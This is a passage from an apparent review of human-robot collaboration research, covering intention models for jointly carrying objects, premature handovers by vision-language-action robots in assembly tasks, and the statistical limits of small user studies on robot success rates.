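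Earlier work on carrying also used forecasts. According to Yang and Mavrogiannis, *It Takes Two* (Ng, Liu and Kennedy, 2023) estimates the future motion of the carried object, while *Diffusion Co-Policy* (2023), by the same team, is one of the methods that predict forces. Yang and Mavrogiannis's model predicts further ahead than the earlier forecasts of object motion, and its predictions directly set the robot's intended motion.

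### When the partners want different things

In Rysbek and colleagues' tray-carrying study, the robot had to work out which of three places, each half a metre from the start, the person wanted to reach. The person and the robot each had one of three roles. A partner with a hard goal had to reach a particular place, one with a soft goal could give way, and a follower had no goal.

The robot's intention model uses the tray's movement and the person's force to estimate which of the three destinations the person wants. Rysbek and colleagues trained it on 12 carries by two people, and it correctly classified 93 percent of the data from another six. If the person seems to want a different destination, the robot pushes harder towards its own. If its goal is soft, it tries the person's destination once the two pull hard enough against each other.

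| Robot's assignment | What counts as success | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | The tray reaches the person's goal | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Soft goal | The tray reaches a place that both assignments allow | 117 of 130 (90%) |
| Hard goal | The tray reaches the robot's goal | 78 of 90 (87%) |

In 13 of the 29 failures, the robot made a safety stop because the opposing forces became too large. In another five, the person mixed up the destinations. The partners misunderstood each other in six trials with soft goals, and in one trial the person pushed too weakly for the robot to recognise the direction. In the other four, the tray didn't reach the robot's hard goal, perhaps because the person hadn't noticed the conflict or the robot had pushed too gently. The overall success rate of 88 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often the robot read the person correctly.

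Some successes also mean that the person didn't reach their own goal. When the robot had a hard goal, it succeeded by getting the tray to its own destination, even if the person had been told to go elsewhere. When both partners had soft goals, the robot sometimes gave way, and the tray went to the person's goal in 26 of 60 trials and to the robot's in the other 34.

The follower trials are the closest to ordinary assistance, but they may not have needed an intention model, because a passive, compliant robot would also have let people take the tray wherever they wanted. Rysbek and colleagues used such a robot to record their training data but did not include it in the main experiment. An intention model is more clearly useful when the robot has a destination of its own, because the robot must detect a disagreement before it can resolve it.

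Rysbek and colleagues compare the robot with human pairs only qualitatively. They note that people also had misunderstandings with each other and sometimes failed to notice that their partner had a hard goal. They give no success rate for the pairs, so it is unclear whether the robot did better or worse than a human partner.

### Asking instead of inferring

A robot carrying an object with a person could let that person state an intention, which might be simpler and more accurate than inferring it from a push. Domínguez-Vidal, Rodríguez and Sanfeliu (2024) compared the two approaches in *Perception–Intention–Action Cycle in Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks*. Of their 58 volunteers, 27 took part in a test of whether stating an intention helps, 13 provided training data for a force predictor, and 18 took part in a comparison of the predictor with stated intentions.

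Each volunteer held one end of an 80-centimetre steel bar and a wheeled robot held the other. The robot planned a route around the walls to a known goal, but the person's push also influenced its course. Buttons on the handle let the person tell the robot what they wanted.

In the first round, the pair came to a no-entry sign that the robot couldn't read. Without the buttons, the person had to force the robot back until it chose another route. With them, the person could either tell it to abandon its current path or take the lead. The average force fell from 8.6 to 5.7 newtons, and force was also lower in the last quarter of the trial, after the robot had changed course. Domínguez-Vidal and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit of the buttons, but the trial with buttons always came later, so practice could explain part of the reduction.

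The second round used a new course with at least eight possible routes. The predictor took in two seconds of data, including the person's force and the robot's surroundings, and forecast the person's force over the next second. The robot used this forecast to judge whether the person wanted to go straight or turn. The buttons now meant left, middle and right.

| | Neither | Prediction | Buttons | Both |
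|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 58 s | 61 s | 73 s | 67 s |
| Average force | 6.8 N | 8.0 N | 5.2 N | 6.7 N |
| Highest force | 16.3 N | 19.4 N | 13.8 N | 22.4 N |

The only significant difference in these measurements was between prediction and buttons, in average force. Domínguez-Vidal and colleagues report 92 percent accuracy for forecasts one second ahead, yet prediction did not significantly reduce time or force compared with using neither aid, possibly because the person still has to push for the model to learn from the pushes. The buttons gave the robot the same kind of information without that effort, although they did not make the task faster.

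People's opinions were more favourable to prediction. After trying prediction and buttons separately, they were split over which suited the task better. They found the buttons safer and easier, and prediction smoother. After trying both together, more than three-quarters preferred the combination. Participants also trusted it significantly more than prediction alone.

The order of the trials weakens these comparisons. Everyone started with neither aid and finished with both. Only the order of the prediction and button trials alternated. Some of the improvement in ratings may therefore have come from getting used to the robot. The study also reports no success rate, so it can't show whether prediction or buttons prevent failures.

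Spoken instructions did come with a much higher success rate in a different carrying study. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, asked ten people to carry a plastic pipe with a wheeled robot through a space with four to seven obstacles. The person and the robot both knew the goal in advance, so the person only had to communicate how to get there, for example which side of an obstacle to take or when to move back a little.

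The CaPE system first generates several routes that pass the obstacles on different sides. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, then turns the person's instruction into a short program. The program can choose a route, move or rotate a point on it, add a point, or make the robot wait. A checker rejects any change that would lead to a collision on the map.

Each participant did one trial with each of four versions of the robot, with the order and the obstacle layouts randomised.

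| Version | Successful carries |
|---|---|
| CaPE with Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model | 7 of 10 |
| CaPE with a smaller, specially trained model | 7 of 10 |
| Route planner without instructions | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro drawing the route directly | 1 of 10 |

This difference is large even with only ten trials per version, and the baselines left plenty of room for improvement. The results for the version that drew its own routes show that hearing the instruction wasn't enough. Most baseline failures across Shi and colleagues' experiments came from physically impossible paths, such as ones that ran through or too close to obstacles.

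However, understanding the person probably explains only part of the gain. For eight of the ten participants, CaPE with Gemini also moved points further from obstacles when the person had given only a general direction. Shi and colleagues say this extra clearance made the routes less sensitive to errors in the robot's position and movement. A route planner with wider safety margins might therefore have succeeded more often without any instructions. Testing such a planner would have shown how much the instructions added.

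CaPE also reached 80 percent success in a simulated household, compared with 8 percent for the route planner alone. The person and the robot moved separate objects through the same rooms, so the task involved no joint carrying. The simulated person followed a fixed path, and another language model generated its instructions. The prompt required the robot to give way in every conflict, but a real person might step aside. When Shi and colleagues removed the collision checker, success fell to 60 percent, so the result depended on more than interpreting instructions.

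### Humanoids that carry without inferring a destination

Several recent humanoid robots can help a person carry an object without a separate module that estimates where the person wants to go, although they still need some other source of direction.

In *COACT*, a humanoid and its human partner each performed half of the same recorded motion, so they had effectively agreed on the route and timing beforehand. The humanoid lifted, carried and put down seven different objects with three partners, and succeeded in 92 of 120 trials (77 percent). *COACT* leaves inferring a person's changing goals to future work.

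This success rate is not comparable with the 35 out of 36 for Yang and Mavrogiannis's robot, because the humanoid had to walk, grip the object itself, and let go at the end, while their robot already held the box when each trial began. *COACT* includes no human trials of the same robot with an intention model, so the 77 percent doesn't show how much such a model would help or hurt.

A model of the partner still mattered during training. The humanoid learned in simulation with a virtual partner that applied limited forces to the object and shared its weight. Its success rate in simulation was 84 percent after training with this partner and about 74 percent with either of two alternatives. When the objects started in unfamiliar positions, the rates were 47 percent with this partner and 37 and 28 percent with the alternatives. A robot can therefore benefit from assumptions about people even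 if it never estimates what its current partner wants.

*Heave-Ho* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses spoken commands to provide the direction. It divides a carry into short steps such as lifting, walking forward and turning. A leader, either a robot or a person, says the next step aloud, and the robots start it on a shared schedule. Teams with at least one person succeeded in 46 of 50 trials. They completed all ten carries through a narrow door but only seven of ten up a flight of stairs, where foot placement had little margin for error.

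The people in these teams had co-written the study, so they knew the system well. When a robot led, they also had to adapt to its plan, whereas usually the robot has to infer what the person wants. Stating the next step may help mainly by getting everyone to start together. In a comparison using only robots, Chen and colleagues gave each robot its own copy of a planner but no shared starting signal. The robot-only teams failed all 40 trials across four carrying tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the robots starting their steps at different moments.

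A humanoid can also take its direction from the person's push. In *COLA*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to do this using only its own body sensors. When someone pulls on the object, the robot's joints end up slightly away from their target positions, and this difference indicates the force. The robot learned to respond by practising with a simulated partner. It never outputs a separate estimate of the person's goal.

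Du and colleagues also tested a version that estimated the goal explicitly. In simulation, it matched the partner's speed less closely, with an average error of 0.235 metres per second, compared with 0.109 for the main version. The average horizontal force was also higher, at 19.1 newtons compared with 14.6. They conclude that learning the interaction implicitly works better. But the explicit version also lacked the extra layer of corrections that the main version learned for carrying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating the goal.

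Another result in the same study suggests that knowing the goal can help. When Du and colleagues gave the robot a command for the intended movement, the average force fell 16 percent, from 14.6 to 12.3 newtons. This is similar to testing a robot that knows the person's true intention, so a good intention model could reduce effort somewhat. The study reports no success rate with people. Its 23 participants rated videos of carrying and did not work with the robot themselves.

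*PAINT* (2026) is sometimes close to these systems in method, but it estimates intention explicitly. Its legged robots represent what the partner wants as a force and a torque on the carried object, and estimate both from their own body sensors without a dedicated force sensor. This is a narrow form of intention because it describes how the partner is pushing, not where they want to end up.

Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport*, also trained a humanoid to infer intention, using an explicit signal based on a simplified model of how people guide a load. They report higher task success with different loads and substantially less guiding force during sustained carrying. This result conflicts with Du and colleagues' conclusion that explicit estimates are the poorer choice, and suggests that how a robot learns to use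 the estimate may matter more than whether it has one.

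## Do robots trained end to end need a separate intention model?

Robots trained end to end can finish a shared task without a separate intention model, at least in the laboratory assemblies researchers have tried. They tend to get the timing wrong, for example by handing over a tool before the person is ready. Researchers have reduced such errors without adding an intention model, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows whether adding one would raise the success rate.

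A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns when to help from its demonstrations. In these, a person operates the robot and delivers a screwdriver when a worker holds out a hand. After enough examples, the model produces a similar movement when the robot's cameras show an outstretched hand.

### Three assembly tasks

Xu and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the coloured-block task, the person places a block and the robot adds one of a matching colour. In the chair task, the person bolts a seat and a back to a miniature chair in either order, and the robot must work out which part the person has started on to hand over the right screwdriver and bolts. The radio task takes about five and a half minutes and includes ten handovers and two steps that the robot does alone.

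Two networks were trained on the blocks and the chair, with 100 demonstrations per task. One, π0.5, had already learned general manipulation from a large collection of robot data, while the other, a diffusion transformer, had no such pretraining. Each network then did ten runs per task with a person who did not appear in the demonstrations.

| | Without pretraining | Pretrained (π0.5) |
|---|---|---|
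| Blocks: progress | 95% | 100% |
| Blocks: time | 120 s | 71 s |
| Chair: progress | 50% | 100% |
| Chair: time | 318 s | 121 s |
| Chair: wrong choices per run, such as the wrong screwdriver | 5.9 | 0.1 |

The pretrained network finished every run. The other network handled the chair in only one of the two orders and failed the half of the runs that used the other, although the demonstrations contained both equally often. An explicit belief about "seat" or "back" would have helped the experimenters see what the failing network was getting wrong, but the pretrained network succeeded without one. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

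Learning to work with a person seems to take more training than learning to handle the objects. With the radio, 20 demonstrations were enough for π0.5 to make no manipulation errors, but it needed up to 60 to learn the handovers reliably. This estimate is based on only five runs for each amount of data.

The demonstrations also have to show the robot waiting for the right signal. The operators who recorded the *HABIT* data knew the order of the steps, so they could have started moving before their partner pointed. A network can't learn to follow a gesture that comes after the robot's response. The team therefore told operators to act only on what they saw their partner do, and varied how long the partner waited before pointing. Networks trained on these recordings generally succeeded more often than those trained on the same tasks without a person present. The largest gains came when the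 person and the robot worked in parallel in a shared space. In joint tasks, the most common coordination error was still that the robot started the next step before the person had finished.

Success in one laboratory's assembly tasks doesn't carry over to collaboration in general. In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 and two other networks to 13 tasks with simulated people. The best success rates were 53 percent when the person gave a cue, 50 percent when the person and robot worked together, and 10 percent when the person interfered. On a real robot, adding simulated interactions to a small set of real training demonstrations raised one network's success rate from 10 to 43 percent without a separate intention model.

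### Why the robot hands over too early

Xu and colleagues traced the early handovers to the way these networks plan. The network takes each set of camera images and outputs a block of 16 future movements, which covers 1.6 seconds of a demonstration. The robot carries out the first part of the block, takes new images and plans again.

Suppose in one demonstration, the robot is holding a screwdriver while the person tightens a bolt. One second after a particular image, the operator sees the person hold out a hand and starts the handover. The training block for that image then contains ten waiting movements followed by six handover movements. The image shows only a busy person, so the network learns that a handover can follow such an image.

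When the robot later waits beside someone who is busy, the network sometimes generates a similar block. If the robot carries out only the first eight movements, it waits and then looks again, but if it carries out 12, it also makes the first two movements of the handover. This leaves the arm slightly away from where it waited in the demonstrations, and small shifts like this can add up until the robot commits to a handover nobody asked for. Xu and colleagues call the underlying problem action leakage, because movements from after the person's signal leak into examples from before it.

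Training on more examples of waiting makes false starts less likely but doesn't remove their cause. Planning again after every few movements also helps, but it makes the motion jerkier. Developers had adopted planning in blocks partly because a robot that plans one movement at a time can pause and never start again.

### Steering towards waiting positions

Xu and colleagues' remedy leaves the trained network as it is. Their software first searches the demonstrations for places where the robot's hand often stayed, and treats these as waiting positions. When the hand is near one, the network generates 16 candidate blocks instead of one. Each candidate gets a score r between 0 and 1, which is higher if the hand would end up close to the waiting position. The software then shifts the probabilities:

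new probability of a block ∝ original probability × exp(2 × r)

A block that scores 1 becomes about 7.4 times as probable relative to one that scores 0. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest score, and a second mechanism pulls the commanded positions back towards the waiting position. If no candidate stays near that position, both mechanisms switch off and the robot goes ahead.

The robot therefore leaves only when almost all its candidates involve leaving. If each candidate independently had a 90 percent chance of being a handover, all 16 would be handovers only about 19 percent of the time. This works somewhat like a high confidence threshold, which makes sense when a premature handover is worse than a short wait. But the software is only biased toward staying put and never estimates whether the person is ready.

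To test steering, the team had the robot hold an object for five minutes beside someone who sat still. When the robot carried out all 16 movements before looking again, it made an average of 2.8 premature handovers without steering and none with it. With 12 movements, the average was already only 0.2 without steering, and it was 0.1 with it. In a separate test on the radio task, also with 12 movements, the robot made seven premature handovers without steering and none with it, but each version had only two trials. Steering also slowed the robot's response to a real request from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

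### The study with 16 people

Sixteen people then built the radio with two versions of the pretrained robot. The short-horizon version carried out four movements before taking new images, and the long-horizon version carried out 12 and used steering. Both ran at 1.5 times the demonstration speed, so the short-horizon version took new images about every 0.27 seconds and the long-horizon version about every 0.8 seconds.

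All participants completed the radio with both versions, and neither made a premature handover. The long-horizon version was faster but bumped people's hands more often (0.5 times per participant, compared with 0.06). It had fewer failures that required a reset but more mistakes it could recover from, such as having to grasp an object again.

Seven of the eight bumps with the long-horizon version happened away from the waiting positions, in places where steering has no effect. Xu and colleagues blame the longer gap between images. Most of the bumps were light touches, and they tended to happen when people held out a hand higher than in the demonstrations or near the edge of the camera's view.

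Every build was completed, but the robots failed roughly once per build, and an experimenter had to reset them each time. Both versions also scored below average for usability.

Neither version had an explicit intention model, so the study does not test whether one would help. It does not isolate the effect of steering either, because the versions also carried out different numbers of movements at a time.

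### Combining a VLA with a user's commands

Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, did add explicit inference to an existing VLA, without retraining it. A person tells the robot what to do by voice and can correct its movements with a joystick. The software treats each joystick command as evidence of the movement the person wants:

P(movement, given the command) ∝ P(command, given the movement) × P(movement)

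The VLA supplies the last term, the probability of each movement before the person touched the joystick. Suppose the VLA is equally likely to head for a red cup on the left or a blue cup on the right, and the person is four times as likely to push right when they want the blue cup as when they want the red one. A push to the right then raises the probability of heading for the blue cup from 50 to 80 percent. If the VLA had already picked the red cup, averaging its movement with the person's would have partly cancelled both.

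The software also prompts the person to take over when the robot is about to grasp or release something, since VLAs often fail then. Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange a table in five steps, such as putting a grape in a drawer and a pen in a cup, with a seven-minute limit.

| | Joystick only | VLA alone | Assistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 305.9 s | Always timed out | 324.5 s |
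| Steps completed | 96.3% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Time spent using the joystick | All | None | 41.7% |

The rise from 13.7 to 91.3 percent is mostly evidence that the VLA needed a person's help. With the joystick alone, people completed slightly more steps and finished sooner. The combined system, Assistron, reduced their effort: they used the joystick for about 135 seconds instead of 306, though they also spent about 48 seconds on voice commands. They found Assistron less demanding, mentally and physically, than the joystick alone, but trusted it less. The published percentages fit 16 people (73 of 80 steps with Assistron and 77 with the joystick) rather than 17.

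The study found that assistance saved the most time for people who were slow with the joystick (correlation 0.76). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the time saved is the joystick time minus the assisted time. The correlation would be about 0.71 even if people's joystick and assisted times were unrelated and varied equally.

A smaller test, with only the drawer and the grape, gives better evidence about the inference itself. The robot's path was significantly shorter with Bayesian blending than with simple averaging or direct control, but its time was significantly shorter only when compared with direct control. In both tests, the user steers and the robot does all the physical work, so *Assistron* does not show what inferring intention adds when two partners share the physical work.

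### What an explicit signal could add

One argument for a separate intention model is that VLAs are bad at staying still when they have no task. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLAs an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every trial, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. Telling them "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Typical training data contain no examples of a robot being asked to hold still, and some developers delete the parts where the robot is motionless.

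Jang and colleagues conclude that a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and whether to start now. However, this is the robot's own intention, not a human's, and their simulations had no human partner. *GazeVLA* (2026) also uses "intention" for the robot's, meaning the object it will act on next.

A separate check on the person's intention might prevent some false starts. *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* (2026) describes a check that decides whether someone means to hand the robot an object. Adding information about the person's gaze and the object cut false alarms from 95.5 to 13.6 percent. These figures measure how well the check recognizes intention. A robot that waits for a clearer signal may respond later.

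*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with and without an explicit signal. A person wearing camera glasses looks at an object and says a keyword, and the software outlines that object in the robot's camera image. With this signal, a humanoid handed over the correct cup in 88 percent of 50 trials, compared with 22 percent for the same underlying vision-language-action model without it. When the person changed the target partway through, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with four and five for two versions that identified the target from a verbal description.

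These are large gains, but the person is telling the robot what they want, much as Domínguez-Vidal and colleagues' volunteers did with buttons. Marking the object may also matter more than whether the mark comes from gaze or a description. In a task with several similar cups, the success rate was 94 percent with one of the description-based versions, 92 percent with gaze and 44 percent with the plain VLA. A model that predicted the target could mark it in the same way, and the gain would then depend on how often the prediction was right.

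In *Robotic Assistant*, An, Yang and Katzschmann (2025) came closer to modelling a partner. A person pointed at one of two cubes, and the robot had to pick it up and hand it over. During training, the VLA also had to predict the position of the person's hand and the colour of the cube they wanted. This extra task modestly improved its predictions on recorded data, but the team did not run enough real trials to compare success with and without it.

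The robot succeeded in one of ten trials with a person who was not in the training data. In the other nine, it failed to recognise which cube the person meant. The extra predictions were useful for diagnosis, because their error was also higher for a new person. The team switched them off after training, so they did not help the robot during the task.

Explicit reasoning can also help with indirect requests. *IntentionVLA* (2025) tested remarks such as "My phone is out of battery", which should lead the robot to put the phone on its charger. Its model succeeded 45 percent of the time with such remarks and 48 percent with direct instructions, while all the comparison models fell below 20 percent on the remarks. However, the robot worked alone, and the models differed in more than the reasoning step. In *WCM* (2026), people asked a robot aloud to fetch or move things, and it succeeded in 85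 of 115 trials, but the study reports results for only one version of the robot.

A separate intention model may be most useful when the VLA lacks the information it needs to infer what its partner wants. Most VLAs use cameras and language but not force, and even a learned carrying policy such as *COACT* runs without measuring the partner's push. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) presents a module that interprets a brief push on a robot's arm as one of five requests: move this way, keep clear, slow down, stop or switch target. The module scored 0.904 for recognition, where 1 is perfect, but that score does not measure how much the module would improve a VLA's success rate.

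A separate intention model might also help by keeping track of what the person did earlier. In Xu and colleagues' tasks, a single moment was enough to tell what the person wanted, so the robot did not need to combine clues over time as a Bayesian filter does. *HEIR* (2026) found that models that take in images and language understood people's intentions better when given context from earlier episodes. A long job in which the person's next step depends on something they did ten minutes ago would therefore be a harder test of a VLA without a separate model.

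Xu and colleagues' chair task would be a good direct test of an intention model. The same VLA could do the task with and without an estimate of which part the person is working on and whether they are ready for a handover. In a third condition, an experimenter could replace the estimate with the correct information. The number of resets and premature handovers would matter more than the completion rate, which was already 100 percent without an intention model.

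## What can ten or twenty participants show about success rates?

An experiment with ten or twenty participants can detect a very large difference in success rates, but not a small one. Suppose ten people each do one trial with each of two robots, and one robot succeeds nine times. By Fisher's exact test, the difference is statistically significant only if the other robot succeeds three times or fewer. With twenty people, 18 successes are significantly better than 11, but not than 12.

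"Significant" here means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two robots were equally good.

### Seven successes against two

In Shi and colleagues' pipe-carrying study, ten people tried each version of the robot once, and CaPE, the version that followed spoken instructions, succeeded seven times. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a count reasonably well. For seven out of ten, the exact interval starts at 35 percent, because a robot with that true rate would succeed seven or more times in 2.5 percent of such studies. The upper end is the true rate at which a robot would succeed seven or fewer times in 2.5 percent of them.

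| Version | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CaPE, with either model | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Route planner without instructions | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Gemini drawing the route | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. For seven against two, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07. That test treats the trials as if different people had done them. A paired test suits this design better, and it uses only the people who succeeded with one version and failed with the other. The best case for CaPE is that five people succeeded only with CaPE and nobody succeeded only with the planner. If the versions were equally good, this would be like tossing a coin five times and getting the same side each time:

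p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

Any other split that fits the totals gives a higher p-value.

Shi and colleagues call CaPE significantly better than both baselines. A one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage for CaPE, would halve the two p-values to about 0.03, but researchers have to choose that test before they see the results. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02 for seven successes against one. However, the usual correction for the four comparisons between a CaPE version and a baseline lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

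The improvement is still probably real, though its size is much less certain. The two CaPE versions together succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the two baselines in 3 of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.001. This test is generous because it combines versions after the fact and counts each person several times. The study was too small to detect even a very large effect reliably. If the true success rates were 70 and 20 percent, Fisher's test would give a significant result in only about 43 percent of studies with ten trials per version.

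### When both robots nearly always succeed

Yang and Mavrogiannis' compliant robot succeeded in 36 of 36 carries, which gives a confidence interval of 90 to 100 percent for its success rate. The version with the learned human model succeeded in 35 of 36, which gives an interval of 85 to 99.9 percent. Either robot could fail once in a hundred carries or once in ten. The results show that neither fails very often on this course, but not that the two are equally reliable.

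The number of trials needed to tell two success rates apart depends on the gap between them. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the gap is real. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent trials per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and the 80 percent power. For success rates of 90 and 95 percent, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so n is about 430.

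| True success rates | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

Raising the success rate from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of failures, which would matter a lot to someone who carries boxes with a robot all day. But Hayne, Luo and Berenson's ball-carrying study, one of the larger ones in this area, had 220 runs per robot, about half the number needed to detect that difference.

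### Sixty trials from ten people

Experimenters often get more trials by asking each person to repeat the task. In Huang and colleagues' connector study, ten people did six trials with each version of the robot, for 60 trials per version. These give less information about how other people would do than 60 trials by 60 people would. Someone who reaches past the robot's arm in an awkward way will probably do it all six times, so that person's trials add little after the first few.

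If each person does m trials, and r is the correlation between the results of two trials by the same person, then

effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If ten participants complete six trials each, and outcomes from the same participant have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials carry as much information as 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would carry as much as ten. For the six people in Yang and Mavrogiannis' study, a correlation of 0.2 would make 36 carries equivalent to 18 independent ones, and the confidence interval for the success rate after a perfect record would start at about 81 percent instead of 90.

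In the ball-carrying study, people's success rates with the baseline robot had a spread of 14 points, when chance alone would produce about 8. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.12. Because each person did 20 runs, even a correlation this small means that the 220 runs provide only about as much information as 70 independent ones.

Differences between people matter less when everyone tries both robots, because a clumsy person is clumsy with each and the effect partly cancels out. But some people may still benefit from the new robot much more than others. In the ball-carrying study, the fall from 31 failures to 9 would have a p-value below 0.001 if all the runs were independent. A paired t-test, which treats each person's success rate with each robot as one measurement, gives about 0.06 if people's success with one robot is unrelated to their success with the other. A weak correlation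 of 0.15 would bring it just under 0.05. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than 440 independent runs would provide.

Another solution is a mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline for each person so that repeated trials by one person don't count as data from new people. Huang and colleagues used mixed models to analyze their questionnaire responses.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

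A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for researchers' choices about what to test, which trials to keep and whom to recruit.

Testing many outcomes makes false positives likely. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, calculate that five independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one. Huang and colleagues' questionnaire had nine ratings, which allow 46 comparisons between pairs of robots. If the robots were all the same, about two of these comparisons would still come out significant by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 46 gives a strict threshold of about 0.001. The tracking robot's advantage over the autonomous one in perceived efficiency meets this threshold, but the finding that people felt less safe with the tracking robot than with the hand-guided one does not (p ≈ 0.04).

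Leaving out trials can also change a result. Three of the four trials that Huang and colleagues excluded were with the checking robot. Its other 57 trials had no assembly failures, so if they were independent, the interval would start at 94 percent. Counting the three excluded trials as failures would lower that to 86 percent. They probably weren't robot failures, but deciding whether to exclude three trials can still change the result by more than most intention models could.

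*Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a study of one robot with several personas, excluded nine of its 45 participants because the robot system failed or people made mistakes in the questionnaires. This may be reasonable when measuring people's opinions of a working robot, but in a study of success rates, excluding breakdowns would remove some of the failures it is meant to count.

The remaining 36 participants in that study had an average age of 23, and all gave themselves the top score for experience with computers. The team had recruited them with flyers on campus. Shi and colleagues' ten participants came from a college, and Yang and Mavrogiannis' six came from their own research group. Intervals calculated from these groups cannot show how often the robots would succeed with warehouse workers in their fifties, who may differ from these participants in strength, patience and willingness to push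 a robot that gets stuck.

People also improve during a study. If they succeed 60 percent of the time on their first carry and 95 percent by their sixth, the average describes neither a newcomer nor an experienced user. Randomising the order of the robots makes the comparison fairer, but each robot's success rate still averages early and late trials. It would help if studies also published the success rate for participants' first trials.

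Most of these systems were tested by their builders. *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) points out that human experimenters make mistakes in repetitive procedures and can influence participants. It describes the same experiment run once by a human and once mostly by a scripted robot. A simpler precaution is to have someone judge from video whether each trial succeeded, without knowing which version of the system was running. This matters most for borderline cases, such as a light bump against an obstacle or an emergency stop that may have been unnecessary.

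### Fewer people are enough for force

A reasonable defense of small studies is that they aren't mainly about success rates. A force sensor gives much more detail about each carry than a record of whether it succeeded. Within-participant designs also need fewer people.

*Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.46 standard deviations with 80 percent power. This takes 152 people if each tries one version, but only 40 if each tries both. The calculation implicitly assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores. If the scores were unrelated, the experimenter would need about 76 people to try both versions.

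Yang and Mavrogiannis publish the averages and standard deviations across their six participants, and these are enough to test this defence. The p-values below come from paired t-tests that assume each participant's scores with the two versions are unrelated. If the same people tend to push harder with both versions, the true p-values are lower.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
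| Learned version against compliant | Average force | −5.2 N | 0.002 |
| Learned version against compliant | Interaction work | −68 J | 0.001 |
| Learned version against compliant | Time | −2.6 s | 0.10 |
| Learned version against planning | Average force | −1.1 N | 0.29 |
| Learned version against planning | Interaction work | −12 J | 0.22 |

The defence holds for the large differences. Even if the people who pushed hardest with one version had pushed least with the other, the p-value for force would be below 0.01. So six people are enough to show that, at least for people like them, a robot that moves by itself takes less effort to work with than one that has to be pushed.

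The defence doesn't hold for the comparison that isolates the human model. The difference in force between the learned and planning versions would be significant only if people's scores with the two versions correlated at about 0.8 or more. That is possible, and Yang and Mavrogiannis could check it from their data. The t-test also assumes that the differences in score roughly follow a bell curve, which nobody can verify with six people. A sign test avoids this assumption, but its p-value would be 0.03 even if all six people pushed less with the learned version.

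### How large studies usually are

A study with ten participants is small even for this field. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) describes its sample of 29 as typical for laboratory studies of human-robot collaboration. Leichtmann and colleagues looked at meta-analyses of human-robot interaction research in general, and the four that reported median sample sizes had medians of 21, 22, 29 and 37.

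Few researchers explain how they chose their number of participants. Bartlett and colleagues checked the papers from two conferences, held in 2019 and 2020, and found 68 that reported experiments with people. Five of them mentioned a power analysis, and only three used one to plan the sample size.

Small studies miss real effects, and the effects they do find tend to look too large. With ten trials per version, a difference is significant under Fisher's test only if it is at least five successes, or 50 percentage points. If the true success rates are 60 and 40 percent, every significant result therefore either exaggerates the 20-point gap at least two and a half times or favours the worse version. Journals prefer significant results, so the exaggerated ones are more likely to be published, and a team that plans its next study around one may recruit too few people.

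Only a few groups have repeated earlier experiments in human-robot interaction. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that came to doubt its own study of 42 people and ran three larger ones, with 140, 200 and 396 participants. None of the three reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. Many of the effects studied in this field are effects on attitudes, which are usually small and depend on the setting. Differences in pushing force are physical and often much larger, so they may be easier to reproduce, but the carrying studies need replication too.

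Some newer studies handle sample size more carefully. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many participants it needed, got 27 and 28, and recruited 32. Both estimates assume a medium to large effect and a one-sided test. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimated its power, the chance of detecting a real effect, after the experiment. With 25 participants, its power was only 41 percent for one of its main hypotheses, but 90 percent for how efficient the interaction seemed on a difficult task. Bartlett and colleagues warn that power calculated from a study's own observed effect adds little to its p-value, so an estimate made before recruitment is more useful.

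### Stopping when there is enough evidence

If a researcher gets a p-value of 0.07 after ten participants, recruiting five more and repeating an ordinary test raises the rate of false positives. A researcher who tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will find a difference between two identical robots about 14 percent of the time.

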